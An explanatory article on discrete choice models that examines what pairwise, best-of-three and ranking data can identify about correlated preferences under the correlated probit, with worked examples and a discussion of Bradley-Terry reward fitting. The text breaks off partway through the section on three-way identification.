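# What pairwise and multi-way comparisons can identify about correlated preferences

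## Choice models, correlated values and the meaning of identification

A choice model describes mathematically how likely people are to pick each option from a set. Psychologists built the first ones to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Economists later applied them to decisions like choosing an occupation or a way of getting to work. More recently, AI developers have used them to turn human ratings of a system's answers into a training signal. In all three fields, the data usually come from people picking the best of two or a few options.

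Many choice models let the values of the options be correlated, which means that people who like one option tend to like, or to dislike, another. Researchers can't observe these values, so they infer them from choices, and what they can infer depends on the questions they ask. Comparisons of two options can identify some features of a model with correlated values, but other features require choices among three or more options, or several answers from the same person.

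### Random utility

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always prefer the same one. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical level, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at the time. He defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. How often the observer prefers one specimen to the other then depends on the gap between their typical levels, the spread of each one's fluctuations, and the correlation between the two fluctuations within a single judgment.

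Strip away the handwriting and the normal distribution, and what remains is the random utility model ("utility" is the economists' word for value). Each option i has a random value X_i, and the respondent picks the option with the highest value in the set shown:

P(i chosen from S) = Pr(X_i ≥ X_j for every j in S).

The randomness can be interpreted in two ways. One person may draw fresh values each time, as Thurstone imagined, or the researcher may draw people at random from a population in which values differ between people but are fixed for each person. The economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that the two interpretations are formally equivalent when each person makes a single choice, and that economists like the second because it fits their usual idea of a rational consumer.

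A respondent's choice depends only on the order of the values, so for a finite list of options the model reduces to a probability for each possible ranking. This result goes back to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959, printed in 1960), which helped bring Thurstone's idea into economics. Later work often defines the model by these ranking probabilities. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), for example, the probability of choosing an option from a set is the total probability of the rankings that place it above everything else in the set.

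Take an invented population in which 40% rank coffee above tea above milk, 30% rank tea, milk, coffee, 20% rank milk, tea, coffee, and the last 10% rank milk, coffee, tea. Adding up the right groups gives every choice probability:

| Options shown | Coffee | Tea | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Coffee and milk | 0.4 | – | 0.6 |
| Tea and milk | – | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

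With three options, the rankings are easy to recover from the table. While 70% of people prefer tea to milk, only 30% pick tea when coffee is also available, so the 40% difference must be people who rank coffee first, tea second and milk last. In general, the probability of the ranking i, j, k equals the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of all three.

Such a subtraction can never be negative if respondents follow a random utility model. With more options the sums get longer, and mathematicians call them Block-Marschak polynomials. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) recounts that the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if none of these sums is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities.

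### The logit and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

To get further, a researcher usually picks a particular distribution for the values. The most popular choice is the logit model, in which X_i is a fixed number μ_i plus noise, and the noise is independent across options with a Gumbel distribution (the probability that it falls below y is exp(−e^(−y))). This odd-looking distribution earns its place because the choice probabilities come out in a very simple form:

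P(i chosen from S) = e^(μ_i) / (sum of e^(μ_j) over all j in S).

For pairs, this choice rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes as a standard tool for paired comparisons. Applying the rule first to the whole set, and then to the items left after each pick, gives a probability for every ranking. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which says that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is on offer. The drinkers in the table violate it. They choose coffee and tea equally often when those are the only options, but in a ratio of four to three when milk is also offered. *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (Ragain and Ugander, 2016) cites the result that any model obeying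 Luce's axiom has the choice probabilities of some logit.

Under IIA, pairwise choice probabilities determine the probabilities for larger sets, so researchers only need to collect data on pairs. For example, if people choose coffee over tea by two to one and tea over milk by three to one, then they must choose coffee, tea and milk 60%, 30% and 10% of the time when all three are available.

Independent noise does not guarantee IIA. Ragain and Ugander note that Thurstone's simplest case, with independent normal noise of equal spread, violates IIA. McFadden reports that among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy it.

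### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu criticized the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example, as Ragain and Ugander retell it, involved two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors and one recording of a Debussy quartet. Later writers replaced the recordings with buses.

Half of a town's commuters drive and half take the blue bus. The bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. Commuters choosing between any two of the three options split evenly, so all three pairwise probabilities are 1/2. Under IIA, these one-to-one ratios must hold when all three options are available, so each has a probability of 1/3. In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire derives the same fall in the car's share, from 1/2 to 1/3, directly from the logit formula.

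But somebody who preferred driving to a blue bus has no reason to switch to a red one. The drivers should keep driving and the bus passengers should split evenly between the two colours, giving shares of 1/4 for each bus and 1/2 for driving. McFadden gets the same shares in an example with two bicycles and a pony.

The two answers imply different distributions of rankings. With shares of 1/3 each and all pairs at 1/2, the six possible orders are equally common, so a third of the town ranks the car between the two buses. It would be strange for so many people to do this when the buses differ only in color. In Debreu's version, nobody ranks the car there, and the other four orders have probability 1/4 each.

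IIA can be reasonable here. Betancourt (2026) notes in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that if the extra bus shortened waiting times or freed up seats, we would expect some drivers to switch to it. But the logit imposes the same pattern of substitution whether or not there is any reason for it.

Correlation accounts for the difference between the two answers. Suppose all three options have normally distributed values with mean 0 and variance 1, the car is independent of both buses, and the buses have correlation ρ. A standard formula for normal variables then gives the car a share of 1/4 + arcsin((1+ρ)/2)/(2π) among the three. This share is 1/3 when ρ is 0, about 0.385 when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.449 when ρ is 0.9, and it approaches 1/2 as ρ approaches 1. (At exactly 1 the buses tie for every commuter, so the colour has to be picked by coin toss.) The pairwise probabilities are 1/2 for every ρ.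 This is the simplest case of a theorem in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) that pairwise comparisons cannot recover the correlations.

### The correlated probit, and what a correlation means

The model in that last calculation is a small correlated probit. In general, the values of n options are jointly normal with a mean vector μ, which holds the average value of each option, and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For a pair of options the choice probability is

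P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij), where s_ij² = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij

and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The quantity s_ij² is the difference variance, the variance of the gap in value between the two options. This is Thurstone's law in modern notation. Two options whose values rise and fall together have a small difference variance even if each of them varies a lot.

For three or more options there is no comparably simple formula. McFadden wrote in 1976 that with more than four options, the model required too much computation to be practical with the standard iterative methods of the day. This helps to explain the logit's popularity.

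In a population, correlations between the values of different options reflect shared tastes. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* gives everyday examples: a voter who favours gun control is more likely than average to favour government-sponsored child care, and a fan of independent films may well like foreign films and care less for Hollywood action. McFadden describes how such patterns can arise. Suppose each option has measurable features, and each person's value for it is a weighted sum of those features plus noise. If the weights differ from person to person, options with similar features will have correlated values. In the bicycle and pony example, differences in people's taste for mechanical or living things shift the values of both bicycles together and the value of the pony separately.

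Within one person, a correlation comes from influences that affect both options at the moment of judging. Thurstone's example is a judge in a generous mood, who sees a little more merit than usual in both specimens. He also noted that a specimen that looks unusually fine can make its neighbour look worse, which makes the fluctuations in judged merit negatively correlated. He thought this contrast effect was slight for handwriting and much stronger for lifted weights and shades of grey.

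A single choice per person cannot separate shared taste from shared mood. Repeated answers might, since a lasting taste should show up again next week and a mood may not.

### Why only differences count

If Thurstone's judge is in a generous mood that raises his values for both specimens by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and so does his judgment. This holds for sets of any size, because adding the same number to all of a respondent's values leaves the highest value highest. The number may be random and differ between respondents, so we get no information from choices about who is more pleased with the options overall. Multiplying all the values by one positive constant doesn't change choices either. Thurstone therefore took one specimen's level as the zero of his scale and that specimen's spread as the unit.

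Cherapanamjeri and colleagues remove this slack with a more symmetrical convention, which changes none of the choice probabilities:

- the entries of μ sum to zero;
- Σ1 = 0, where 1 is the vector of ones, so that every row of Σ sums to zero;
- the trace of Σ, which is the sum of the variances, equals n.

The first two conditions amount to subtracting each respondent's average over the n options from each of that respondent's values. The third fixes the unit. A further assumption is that Σ has rank n − 1, which rules out any other exact dependence among the values. The perfectly correlated buses violate this assumption, so they are covered only as a limiting case.

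This convention can introduce negative correlations. Three options with independent values of equal variance, for example, have correlations of −1/2 after normalisation, because the normalised values must sum to zero. A negative entry in a normalised Σ therefore need not mean that liking one option goes with disliking the other. The difference variances are safer to interpret. A common shift leaves them unchanged, a change of unit multiplies them all by the same factor, and together they determine the normalised Σ completely. Identifying the correlations from data therefore amounts to identifying how large the difference variances are relative to one another.

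### Identification and estimation

Data can fall short because the sample is too small or because the questions are of the wrong kind.

Identification concerns the second. Suppose the researcher had unlimited respondents and so knew the exact probability of every answer to the questions asked. McFadden calls choice probabilities observable in this sense, because observed frequencies converge to them as repetitions increase. If only one value of a parameter fits those probabilities, the parameter is identified. If several values fit, they are observationally equivalent and together form the identified set. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, use both terms to characterise such sets for random utility and a range of other choice models.

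In the drinks example, if the researcher had asked only about pairs, the first three rows of the table would be known exactly and the last would be missing. Coffee's share among all three could be 0.4, as in the original population, or 0.2, if 20% rank the drinks coffee > tea > milk, 20% tea > coffee > milk, 30% tea > milk > coffee and 30% milk > coffee > tea. Any share in between is also possible. More pairwise answers would not narrow this range, however many the researcher collected, but a modest number of best-of-three answers would.

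Thurstone saw that if every pair of specimens had its own correlation, each new equation would add a new unknown and the scale would be impossible to solve for, so he assumed the same correlation for every pair.

Once a model is identified, the next question is how much data is needed to estimate it. Estimating a choice probability near 1/2 with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent answers, and halving that error takes four times as many. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first prove that three-way answers identify the correlated probit, then work out how many answers a good estimate requires. For the second step, they also assume a minimum probability for every possible order of any three options. If one of those orders turns up once in a million answers, the parameters that depend on it may be identified but impossible to estimate well with any affordable survey.

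### The kinds of data

In a pairwise comparison, respondents see two options and choose the better one. In a best-of-three choice, they see three and choose only the best. In a three-way ranking, they put three options in order, and in a full ranking they order the whole list. If respondents follow a random utility model, the subtraction rule from the drinks table implies that pairwise and best-of-three probabilities together carry the same information as three-way ranking probabilities.

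It also matters whether the researcher knows which answers came from the same person. Answers are linked if the researcher knows this and anonymous if not. Suppose 1,000 people each compare coffee with tea, tea with milk, and coffee with milk. Anonymous answers give only three percentages, one for each comparison, while linked answers also show how many of the people who chose coffee over tea also chose tea over milk.

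The two distinctions overlap, because even a single anonymous three-way ranking contains three pairwise preferences held by the same person at the same time. A best-of-three choice contains two such preferences. Separate pairwise answers are not linked in this way.

### What the correlations are for

One use of correlated values is to predict a person's next choice from earlier ones. Under the logit, earlier choices don't help once μ is known. Someone who has just ranked three foreign films above three blockbusters gets the same forecast for the next film as everyone else. With correlated values, each known answer shifts the forecast for the remaining options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this by giving models one person's ranking of four items and having them predict which of two other items that person preferred.

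On synthetic data with equal means and strong correlations, the logit was right half the time, no better than chance, while a correlated probit fitted to best-of-three data was right 79% of the time. The probit's advantage was much smaller on real data. On a set of sushi rankings in which every respondent ranked every item, the median accuracies were 66% for the logit and 68% for the probit, and on a set of joke ratings both scored 61%. The paper attributes this to strong mean effects in these datasets. Some items are more popular than others, and knowing which ones accounts for most of the predictive accuracy.

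The other use is to choose a short menu of options that serves many people. The natural measure of a menu is the average value of each person's favourite item on it. For two options with the same mean μ under the correlated probit, that average is μ + s_12/√(2π), or μ plus about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gap between their values. If the two are perfectly correlated with equal variances, the gap is always zero and the second option adds nothing. If both have variance 1, the second option adds about 0.56 when they are independent and about 0.80 when they are perfectly opposed. The logit gives every pair the same difference variance, so the best menu under the logit is always the options with the highest means.

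In the sushi data, all the models put toro (fatty tuna) on a menu of one. For a menu of two, the logit added maguro (ordinary tuna). The probit fitted to best-of-three data dropped toro and paired maguro with uni (sea urchin), whose value varied widely between people and was negatively correlated with the values of both kinds of tuna. Among respondents held back for testing, more people found their favourite on the probit's menus of two and three items. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues caution that this count is only a rough check on a menu's value, because it doesn't measure how much people would have minded getting their second or third choice.

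## What pairwise comparisons fix and what they leave open

The sushi menu of maguro and uni came from a probit model fitted to best-of-three answers. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to pairwise answers about the same dishes, the best two-dish menu became toro and anago (eel), even though the diners' tastes were the same.

Under the correlated probit, the probability that i beats j is Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij), where s_ij is the standard deviation of the gap between their values. Because Φ is strictly increasing, each probability corresponds to exactly one value of the ratio z_ij = (μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij. A win rate of 76%, for example, means that z_ij is about 0.71. That ratio could come from a mean gap of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 1, or from a population where the average advantage and the spread of opinion around it are both ten times as large, with a mean gap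 of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 10.

The ratio does determine the order of the means, including ties, so unlimited pairwise answers identify that order. Since s_ij is positive, i wins more than half the time only if μ_i is larger than μ_j, and exactly half the time only if the two are equal. Pairwise answers can also be used to test the model. If most people prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a, then no correlated probit fits, because μ_a would have to be larger than μ_b, μ_b larger than μ_c, and μ_c larger than μ_a.

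### The theorem and its simplest case

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise probabilities never identify μ and Σ when there are three or more options. For any μ and Σ that satisfy the paper's normalisation, infinitely many other choices of μ and Σ that also satisfy it give the same probability for every pairwise comparison.

In the simplest case, all the means are equal, as they were for the commuters and their two buses. The numerator of every ratio is then zero, so every pairwise choice probability is 1/2 whatever Σ is, and a researcher learns nothing about Σ from these probabilities.

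For the general proof, the paper measures every value relative to the first option, whose own value becomes zero, and then takes three cases.

- Two of the other options have the same mean. Changing the covariance between them changes only their own difference variance, and their pair stays at 1/2 regardless.
- One of the other options has the same mean as the first. A similar adjustment to that option's variance and covariances changes only its difference variance with the first option, and again the affected pair stays at 1/2.
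- All the means are different. Now nothing can change in isolation, but we can nudge some of the means and then stretch or shrink each s_ij in proportion to the new gap. Every ratio stays where it was. If the nudge is small enough, the new numbers still form a valid covariance matrix.

In the first two cases, we cannot identify a difference variance because of a tie. In the third, the difference variances and the mean gaps can change together without changing the data, which identify only their ratios.

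### How much is missing

The paper doesn't give the number by which the unknowns exceed the observations, but we can count it. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one observed number. The unknowns are the n(n−1)/2 variances of the differences and the n − 1 gaps between successive means, less one because the unit is arbitrary. That makes n(n−1)/2 + n − 2 unknowns, n − 2 more than the observations.

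With three options, the researcher has three numbers for four unknowns. With ten options there are 45 numbers for 53 unknowns, and with a hundred there are 4,950 for 5,048, so the shortfall of n − 2 becomes small relative to the number of unknowns. When the means are all different, the shortfall can be interpreted as the missing spacing of the n means, which takes exactly n − 2 numbers to describe once the zero and the unit are set. Anyone who knew that spacing could compute s_ij as (μ_i − μ_j)/z_ij for every pair, and from the s_ij the whole normalised Σ.

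Pairwise answers carry information about correlation through the variance of each difference relative to the mean gap. Ties remove some of this information, because a tied pair has a ratio of zero whatever its difference variance, so the answers don't reveal that variance. When all ten options are tied, 44 numbers remain undetermined instead of eight.

An invented example with three options shows the effect of one missing number. In model A, the means are equally spaced and the differences between options all have the same variance. In model B, the first gap between means is wider and the second is narrower, and the standard deviations of the corresponding differences change in proportion to the gaps.

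| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between options 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Mean gap between options 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| s_12 | 1.414 | 1.838 |
| s_23 | 1.414 | 0.990 |
| s_13 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 1 beats 2 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 2 beats 3 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 1 beats 3 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Best of three: option 1 | 0.729 | 0.754 |
| Best of three: option 2 | 0.224 | 0.233 |
| Best of three: option 3 | 0.047 | 0.013 |

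No number of pairwise answers can separate these populations, but they differ when all three options are available. The third option is then the favourite of about one person in 21 under A and one in 77 under B. If every option has a variance of 2, the correlation between every two options in A is 0.5, whereas in B it is about 0.75 between options 2 and 3 and only 0.15 between options 1 and 2. In B, the people who like option 3 better than option 1 mostly like option 2 as well, and option 2 has the higher mean, so most of them choose option 2 instead of option 3. Adding option 2 to a menu that already has option 1 also raises the average value of people's favourite by different amounts, 0.20 in A and 0.26 in B.

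A and B are two points on a continuous, bounded range. Standard deviations of differences behave like distances, so s_12 can't exceed s_13 + s_23, and likewise for the other two. If we keep the total gap at 2, this confines the gap between options 1 and 2 to values between 0.5 and 1.5. Over that range, option 3's share among the three falls from 0.079 to 0 and option 1's rises from 0.682 to 0.760. For these two options, the limits are the same across all random utility models with these pairwise probabilities, so assuming that the values are jointly normal does not narrow them. It does narrow the range for option 2, whose share stays between 0.224 and 0.240 under the probit but could be as low as 0.161 in other random utility models.

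### Is "fundamentally insufficient" the right description?

In their abstract, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call pairwise data "fundamentally insufficient" for learning about correlations, and after the theorem they go a little further, describing such data as fundamentally unable to account for correlations. The theorem proves this claim if it means that pairwise data alone cannot determine Σ. It proves the stronger reading, that pairwise data contain no information about Σ, only for equal means.

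The paper's own experiments bear this out. In the synthetic tests of predicting a person's next choice, the researchers also trained a correlated probit on pairwise answers alone. These are the median accuracies for five of their set-ups:

| Means | Covariances | Logit | Probit, pairs | Probit, best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All +1 or −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Equal | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
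| Random | All +1 or −1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Random | None | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With equal means, the pairwise probit does no better than guessing, as the theorem implies. With unequal means and covariances of plus or minus one, it performs as well as the probit trained on best-of-three answers and beats the logit by 16 points. This is probably because such covariances divide the options into two opposed groups. The utilities of two options in the same group rise and fall together, so the one with the higher mean always wins, while either option can win when they come from different groups. Pairwise win rates are therefore enough to sort the options into their groups.

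In the last row, where there were no correlations to find, the pairwise probit did worse than the plain logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues observe that it learned correlations that did not exist, and that in the correlated case the result could depend on the starting values. We would expect this if many solutions fit the data equally well. The researchers fitted all these models by maximum likelihood, which does not favor one such solution over another.

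On real data about sushi, jokes and films, the pairwise probit was less accurate than the logit. Its median accuracy was between one and five percentage points lower in all 16 combinations of dataset and settings that the paper reports. Calling pairwise comparisons "insufficient" is therefore fair as practical advice about this method, even though in most populations they contain some information about Σ. To use that information, a researcher needs either a further assumption that settles the spacing of the means or some three-way answers, which identify the whole model.

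### The shape of the noise

Suppose now that the values are uncorrelated and the noise distribution is unknown. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) asked whether choice probabilities could reveal this distribution in models where each option has a fixed scale value plus independent noise, with the same noise distribution for every option.

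Pairwise probabilities generally don't identify the noise distribution, because they depend only on the difference between two draws, and different distributions can have the same differences. For example, the logit's Gumbel noise has a long tail on the right, and reversing its sign moves that tail to the left. The difference between two reversed draws is the original difference with the two options swapped. Since that difference is distributed symmetrically around zero, the pairwise probabilities don't change, and both models are exactly Bradley-Terry for pairs.

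The two models give different shares for larger sets. In the earlier example, with odds of two to one for coffee over tea and three to one for tea over milk, the logit gave the three drinks shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The upside-down version gives about 63%, 31% and 6%. So a perfect Bradley-Terry fit to every pair is no evidence for IIA, which concerns what happens when a third option is added.

Yellott's own alternatives to the Gumbel are stranger, and he could specify them only through their characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random variable X is f(s), the average of e^(isX), and it determines the distribution of X. Yellott calls these alternatives technically acceptable but "not at all appealing". He found the same ambiguity for exponential noise.

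The normal distribution is the important exception, because no other model of this type can reproduce all the pairwise predictions of Thurstone's simplest case, which has independent normal noise of equal spread. This follows from Harald Cramér's theorem that the difference between two independent variables is normal only if both variables are normal. So when pairs fail to identify the correlated probit, the cause is the correlations and unequal variances, not the normal shape. The exception matters little in practice, though. Yellott recalls that a table in Luce's 1959 book showed virtually identical pairwise predictions for the logit and Thurstone's normal model, and it would take a huge experiment to tell them apart.

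With three options the ambiguity nearly disappears. From pairs, a researcher can learn only the product f(s)f(−s), where f is the characteristic function of the noise. This product is the squared size of the complex number f(s), so the number's direction is lost. Three options give two differences to observe jointly, with characteristic function f(s)f(t)f(−s−t), which preserves the direction except for a constant shift in the noise that affects no choice. Yellott proved that if f is never zero, only distributions of the same type (the same shape, with possibly a different centre and spread) can give the same choice probabilities in all experiments with pairs and triples. The Gumbel meets this condition, so it is the only noise distribution that gives Luce's axiom for triples.

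Yellott suspected that the condition on f was unnecessary, but a year later he found a counterexample. *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) presents two noise distributions whose densities oscillate rapidly under the same envelope, one following a cosine and the other a sine. Their characteristic functions are zero except on three separate intervals. Because there are gaps between the intervals, the directions on the outer two can change without affecting any of the products that three-option experiments determine. The two models agree on every choice from two or three options, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Nobody would propose these distributions as a description of people, so the counterexample matters mainly for stating the theorem correctly.

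Yellott's results are also limited to comparisons of whole models, across every set of scale values the options might have. A single trio of options yields only a few probabilities, which are not enough to determine the shape of a distribution.

### Difficulty or disagreement

A pairwise ratio divides a value gap by a standard deviation. So far, the standard deviation has measured how much people differ about the gap. Psychologists and economists have also used the denominator to represent how hard two options are to compare.

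He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a formula that the psychologist Halff proposed in 1976:

P(i over j) = F((u_i − u_j)/d_ij).

Here u_i is the value of option i, F is an increasing function that treats the two options symmetrically, and d_ij is a distance between the options. Two flats in the same building, identical except that one costs ten dollars less, have a small value gap and a very small distance, so almost everyone picks the cheaper one. A flat in the city and a house in the country may differ more in value, but the distance between them is so large that choices are closer to even. The correlated probit is a special case, with μ for u, s for d and Φ for F. He and Natenzon list several others, including the nested logit.

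The word "distance" carries most of the content. It requires that d_ik is never greater than d_ij + d_jk. Suppose that i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time. The value gap from i to k is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the distance is at most the sum of the two smaller distances, so

(u_i − u_k)/d_ik ≥ ((u_i − u_j) + (u_j − u_k))/(d_ij + d_jk).

The fraction on the right always lies between (u_i − u_j)/d_ij and (u_j − u_k)/d_jk. Therefore the probability that i beats k must be at least the smaller of the probabilities that i beats j and that j beats k. This property is called moderate stochastic transitivity. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) recounts that He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that any pairwise probabilities with this property, slightly refined to handle ties, fit the formula for some u, d and F.

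That theorem gives the exact conditions under which a model of this kind is possible, but it doesn't determine the model's values and distances. Models A and B, for example, have the same pairwise probabilities but different distances. Options 1 and 2 are exactly as hard to compare as options 2 and 3 in A, but nearly twice as hard in B. We therefore need to know more about the options to infer difficulty from pairwise data.

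In a manuscript on product differentiation, He and Natenzon (2024) represent each option as a list of measured attributes. They assume axioms adapted from the theory of choice between lotteries and three further postulates about pairwise choices. With these attributes and assumptions, choice data uniquely identify both vertical differentiation (one option is better than another overall) and horizontal differentiation (the options are different in kind).

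Known attributes help so much because they reduce the number of unknowns. Suppose each person's value for an option is a weighted sum of three attributes, and the weights are jointly normal across the population. The model has three average weights and six variances and covariances, which leaves eight unknowns after fixing the unit. Ten options provide 45 pairwise probabilities. If the options vary enough and the average weights are not all zero, these probabilities identify the model, including its correlations. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, which treats every option as a separate item with no known features.

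Much depends on this assumption, however. The attributes have to be the ones people care about, and their effects have to add up as the model requires. In some of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' film experiments, the models used a numerical description of each film, produced by a language model, instead of a bare label, and the pairwise probit still did worse than the logit.

Pairwise comparisons leave open what d_ij measures when the answers come from many people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) illustrates this with snack choices from an experiment by Clithero. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If each choice depended only on the distance between the two snacks on a single scale of value, the last figure would exceed 84%, because KitKat and Fruit Snacks would be furthest apart.

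One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. Another is that people simply differ. Si shows that the following population, in which nobody ever hesitates, produces the same three figures:

- 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks last;
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, KitKat second and M&M's last;
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, M&M's second and KitKat last;
- 3% rank KitKat first, Fruit Snacks second and M&M's last.

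The correlated probit, which Si does not fit, can also match these figures. The theorem leaves only the ratio of the two mean gaps open, and the triangle inequality on the standard deviations limits that ratio. The mean gap between M&M's and Fruit Snacks must be about 1.9 to 3.3 times the mean gap between KitKat and M&M's. Throughout that range, the difference in value between M&M's and Fruit Snacks has a standard deviation at least nine times that of the difference between the two chocolates. Pairwise data can therefore identify the chocolates as the similar pair if the model holds and the percentages are exact. However, 58% and 61% are close enough to one half for sampling error to move these bounds substantially.

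We cannot tell from the fit whether the large standard deviation reflects two groups with settled tastes or one population of people who waver. The same ambiguity arose between shared taste and shared mood.

Some patterns do distinguish between the two explanations Si compares, which are varying difficulty with identical tastes and varying tastes with no extra difficulty. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. Varying tastes cannot produce this pattern. If each person has a fixed ranking, at most 10% prefer B to A and at most 10% prefer C to B, so at least 80% must prefer A to C. Si shows that the pattern remains impossible when people also make random errors, as long as the errors depend only on value. A single person who finds A and C very hard to compare could produce the pattern, but only under a model looser than moderate utility,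 in which differences in difficulty need not behave like distances.

The opposite case is a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Three equal groups with different rankings can produce this cycle, but difficulty in comparing the options cannot if everyone has the same underlying order. The correlated probit rules out both patterns, so it covers only some of the ways tastes can vary.

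Si then developed a statistical test and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment by Prashnani and colleagues, in which people judged how similar images were. In both, varying tastes alone accounted for more of the observed patterns than varying difficulty did. This better fit did not come from flexibility, because varying tastes were consistent with less of the randomly generated data. The snacks may still have been hard to compare, but the results mean that researchers who pool answers from many people and assume identical tastes can mistake disagreement for difficulty. Repeated answers from the same person, or questions with a known right answer, would help to separate the two. Si describes an experiment by Enke and Shubatt that asked people which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, so that errors, after allowing for the size of the difference, indicated difficulty.

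### When no score model holds

All the models so far assign values to the options. AI developers usually fit one of them, Bradley-Terry, to comparisons between a system's responses without knowing whether any assignment of scores is correct. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts with the data instead. Each record contains a prompt, the winning response and the losing response. For any two responses compared on a prompt, the records determine the probability that one beats the other. The paper calls the collection of these probabilities the conditional preference distribution. It is all the preference information in such data, and it includes nothing about how people would choose among three responses.

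Bradley-Terry scores can represent this collection only if the odds of one response beating another always equal a ratio of two numbers, one for each response. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry holds if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. A response's score is then the logarithm of how often it occurs among winners relative to losers. Conversely, whenever Bradley-Terry holds, some process with independent draws would yield the same preference probabilities.

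Developers can satisfy the condition by design, for example by generating good responses with one system and bad responses with another, then labelling them accordingly. The Bradley-Terry model will then fit, but its scores will describe the two generators, so the good fit is not evidence that human raters share a single scale of value.

When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the usual fitting procedure still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these scores minimise the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted pairwise probabilities. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which comparisons were collected as well as on what people prefer.

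In the snack example, suppose first that people compare KitKat with M&M's and M&M's with Fruit Snacks, but not KitKat with Fruit Snacks. Bradley-Terry fits both observed percentages exactly and places M&M's above Fruit Snacks. It also predicts that KitKat will beat Fruit Snacks 88% of the time, but the true figure is 61%.

Now suppose people compare all three pairs equally often. In this balanced design, the fitted scores rank the candies by total wins. Out of 100 comparisons of each pair, KitKat wins 145, Fruit Snacks 81 and M&M's 74. The scores now put Fruit Snacks above M&M's because Fruit Snacks do much better against KitKat. The fitted model has M&M's winning about 47% of direct comparisons with Fruit Snacks, when they actually win 58%. The two designs produce different rankings from the same people with the same preferences, and collecting more answers in either design would only make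 its own ranking more certain.

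## How three-way choices identify the correlated probit model

Models A and B predict the same probabilities for every pairwise choice but different probabilities for particular rankings. Under A, about 1.6% of people rank option 3 first, option 2 second and option 1 last, compared with only 0.7% under B. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for any number of options, only one normalised μ and Σ can produce a given set of three-way ranking probabilities, so these probabilities identify the correlated probit completely.

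The subtraction rule from the drinks example gives the 1.6% in A as the 24.0% who prefer option 2 to option 1 minus the 22.4% who choose option 2 from all three.

### Three lines and a cloud

The proof starts with three options. After the normalisation described earlier, each respondent's three values sum to zero, so two coordinates are enough to describe them. We can therefore draw each respondent as a point in a plane.

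Respondents who value options 1 and 2 equally lie on a straight line, with those who prefer 1 on one side and those who prefer 2 on the other. Each of the other two pairs has its own line, and all three lines meet at the origin, where the three options tie. The lines cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The slice for 3, 2, 1 lies between the line for options 3 and 2 and the line for options 2 and 1. The slice for 1, 2, 3 is directly opposite it.

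Because the values are jointly normal, the respondents form a cloud that is densest at its centre and usually elliptical. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues stretch the plane until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Stretching keeps the lines straight and leaves every respondent in the same slice, so no probability changes. The only unknown left in the model is where the three lines run relative to the centre of the cloud.

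Pairwise answers determine each line's distance from the centre. If a line is a distance d from the centre, a fraction Φ(d) of the cloud lies on the same side as the centre, so d is the absolute value of the ratio z_ij. In both A and B, the line for options 1 and 2 and the line for options 2 and 3 are each 0.71 from the centre, and the line for options 1 and 3 is 1.41 from it.

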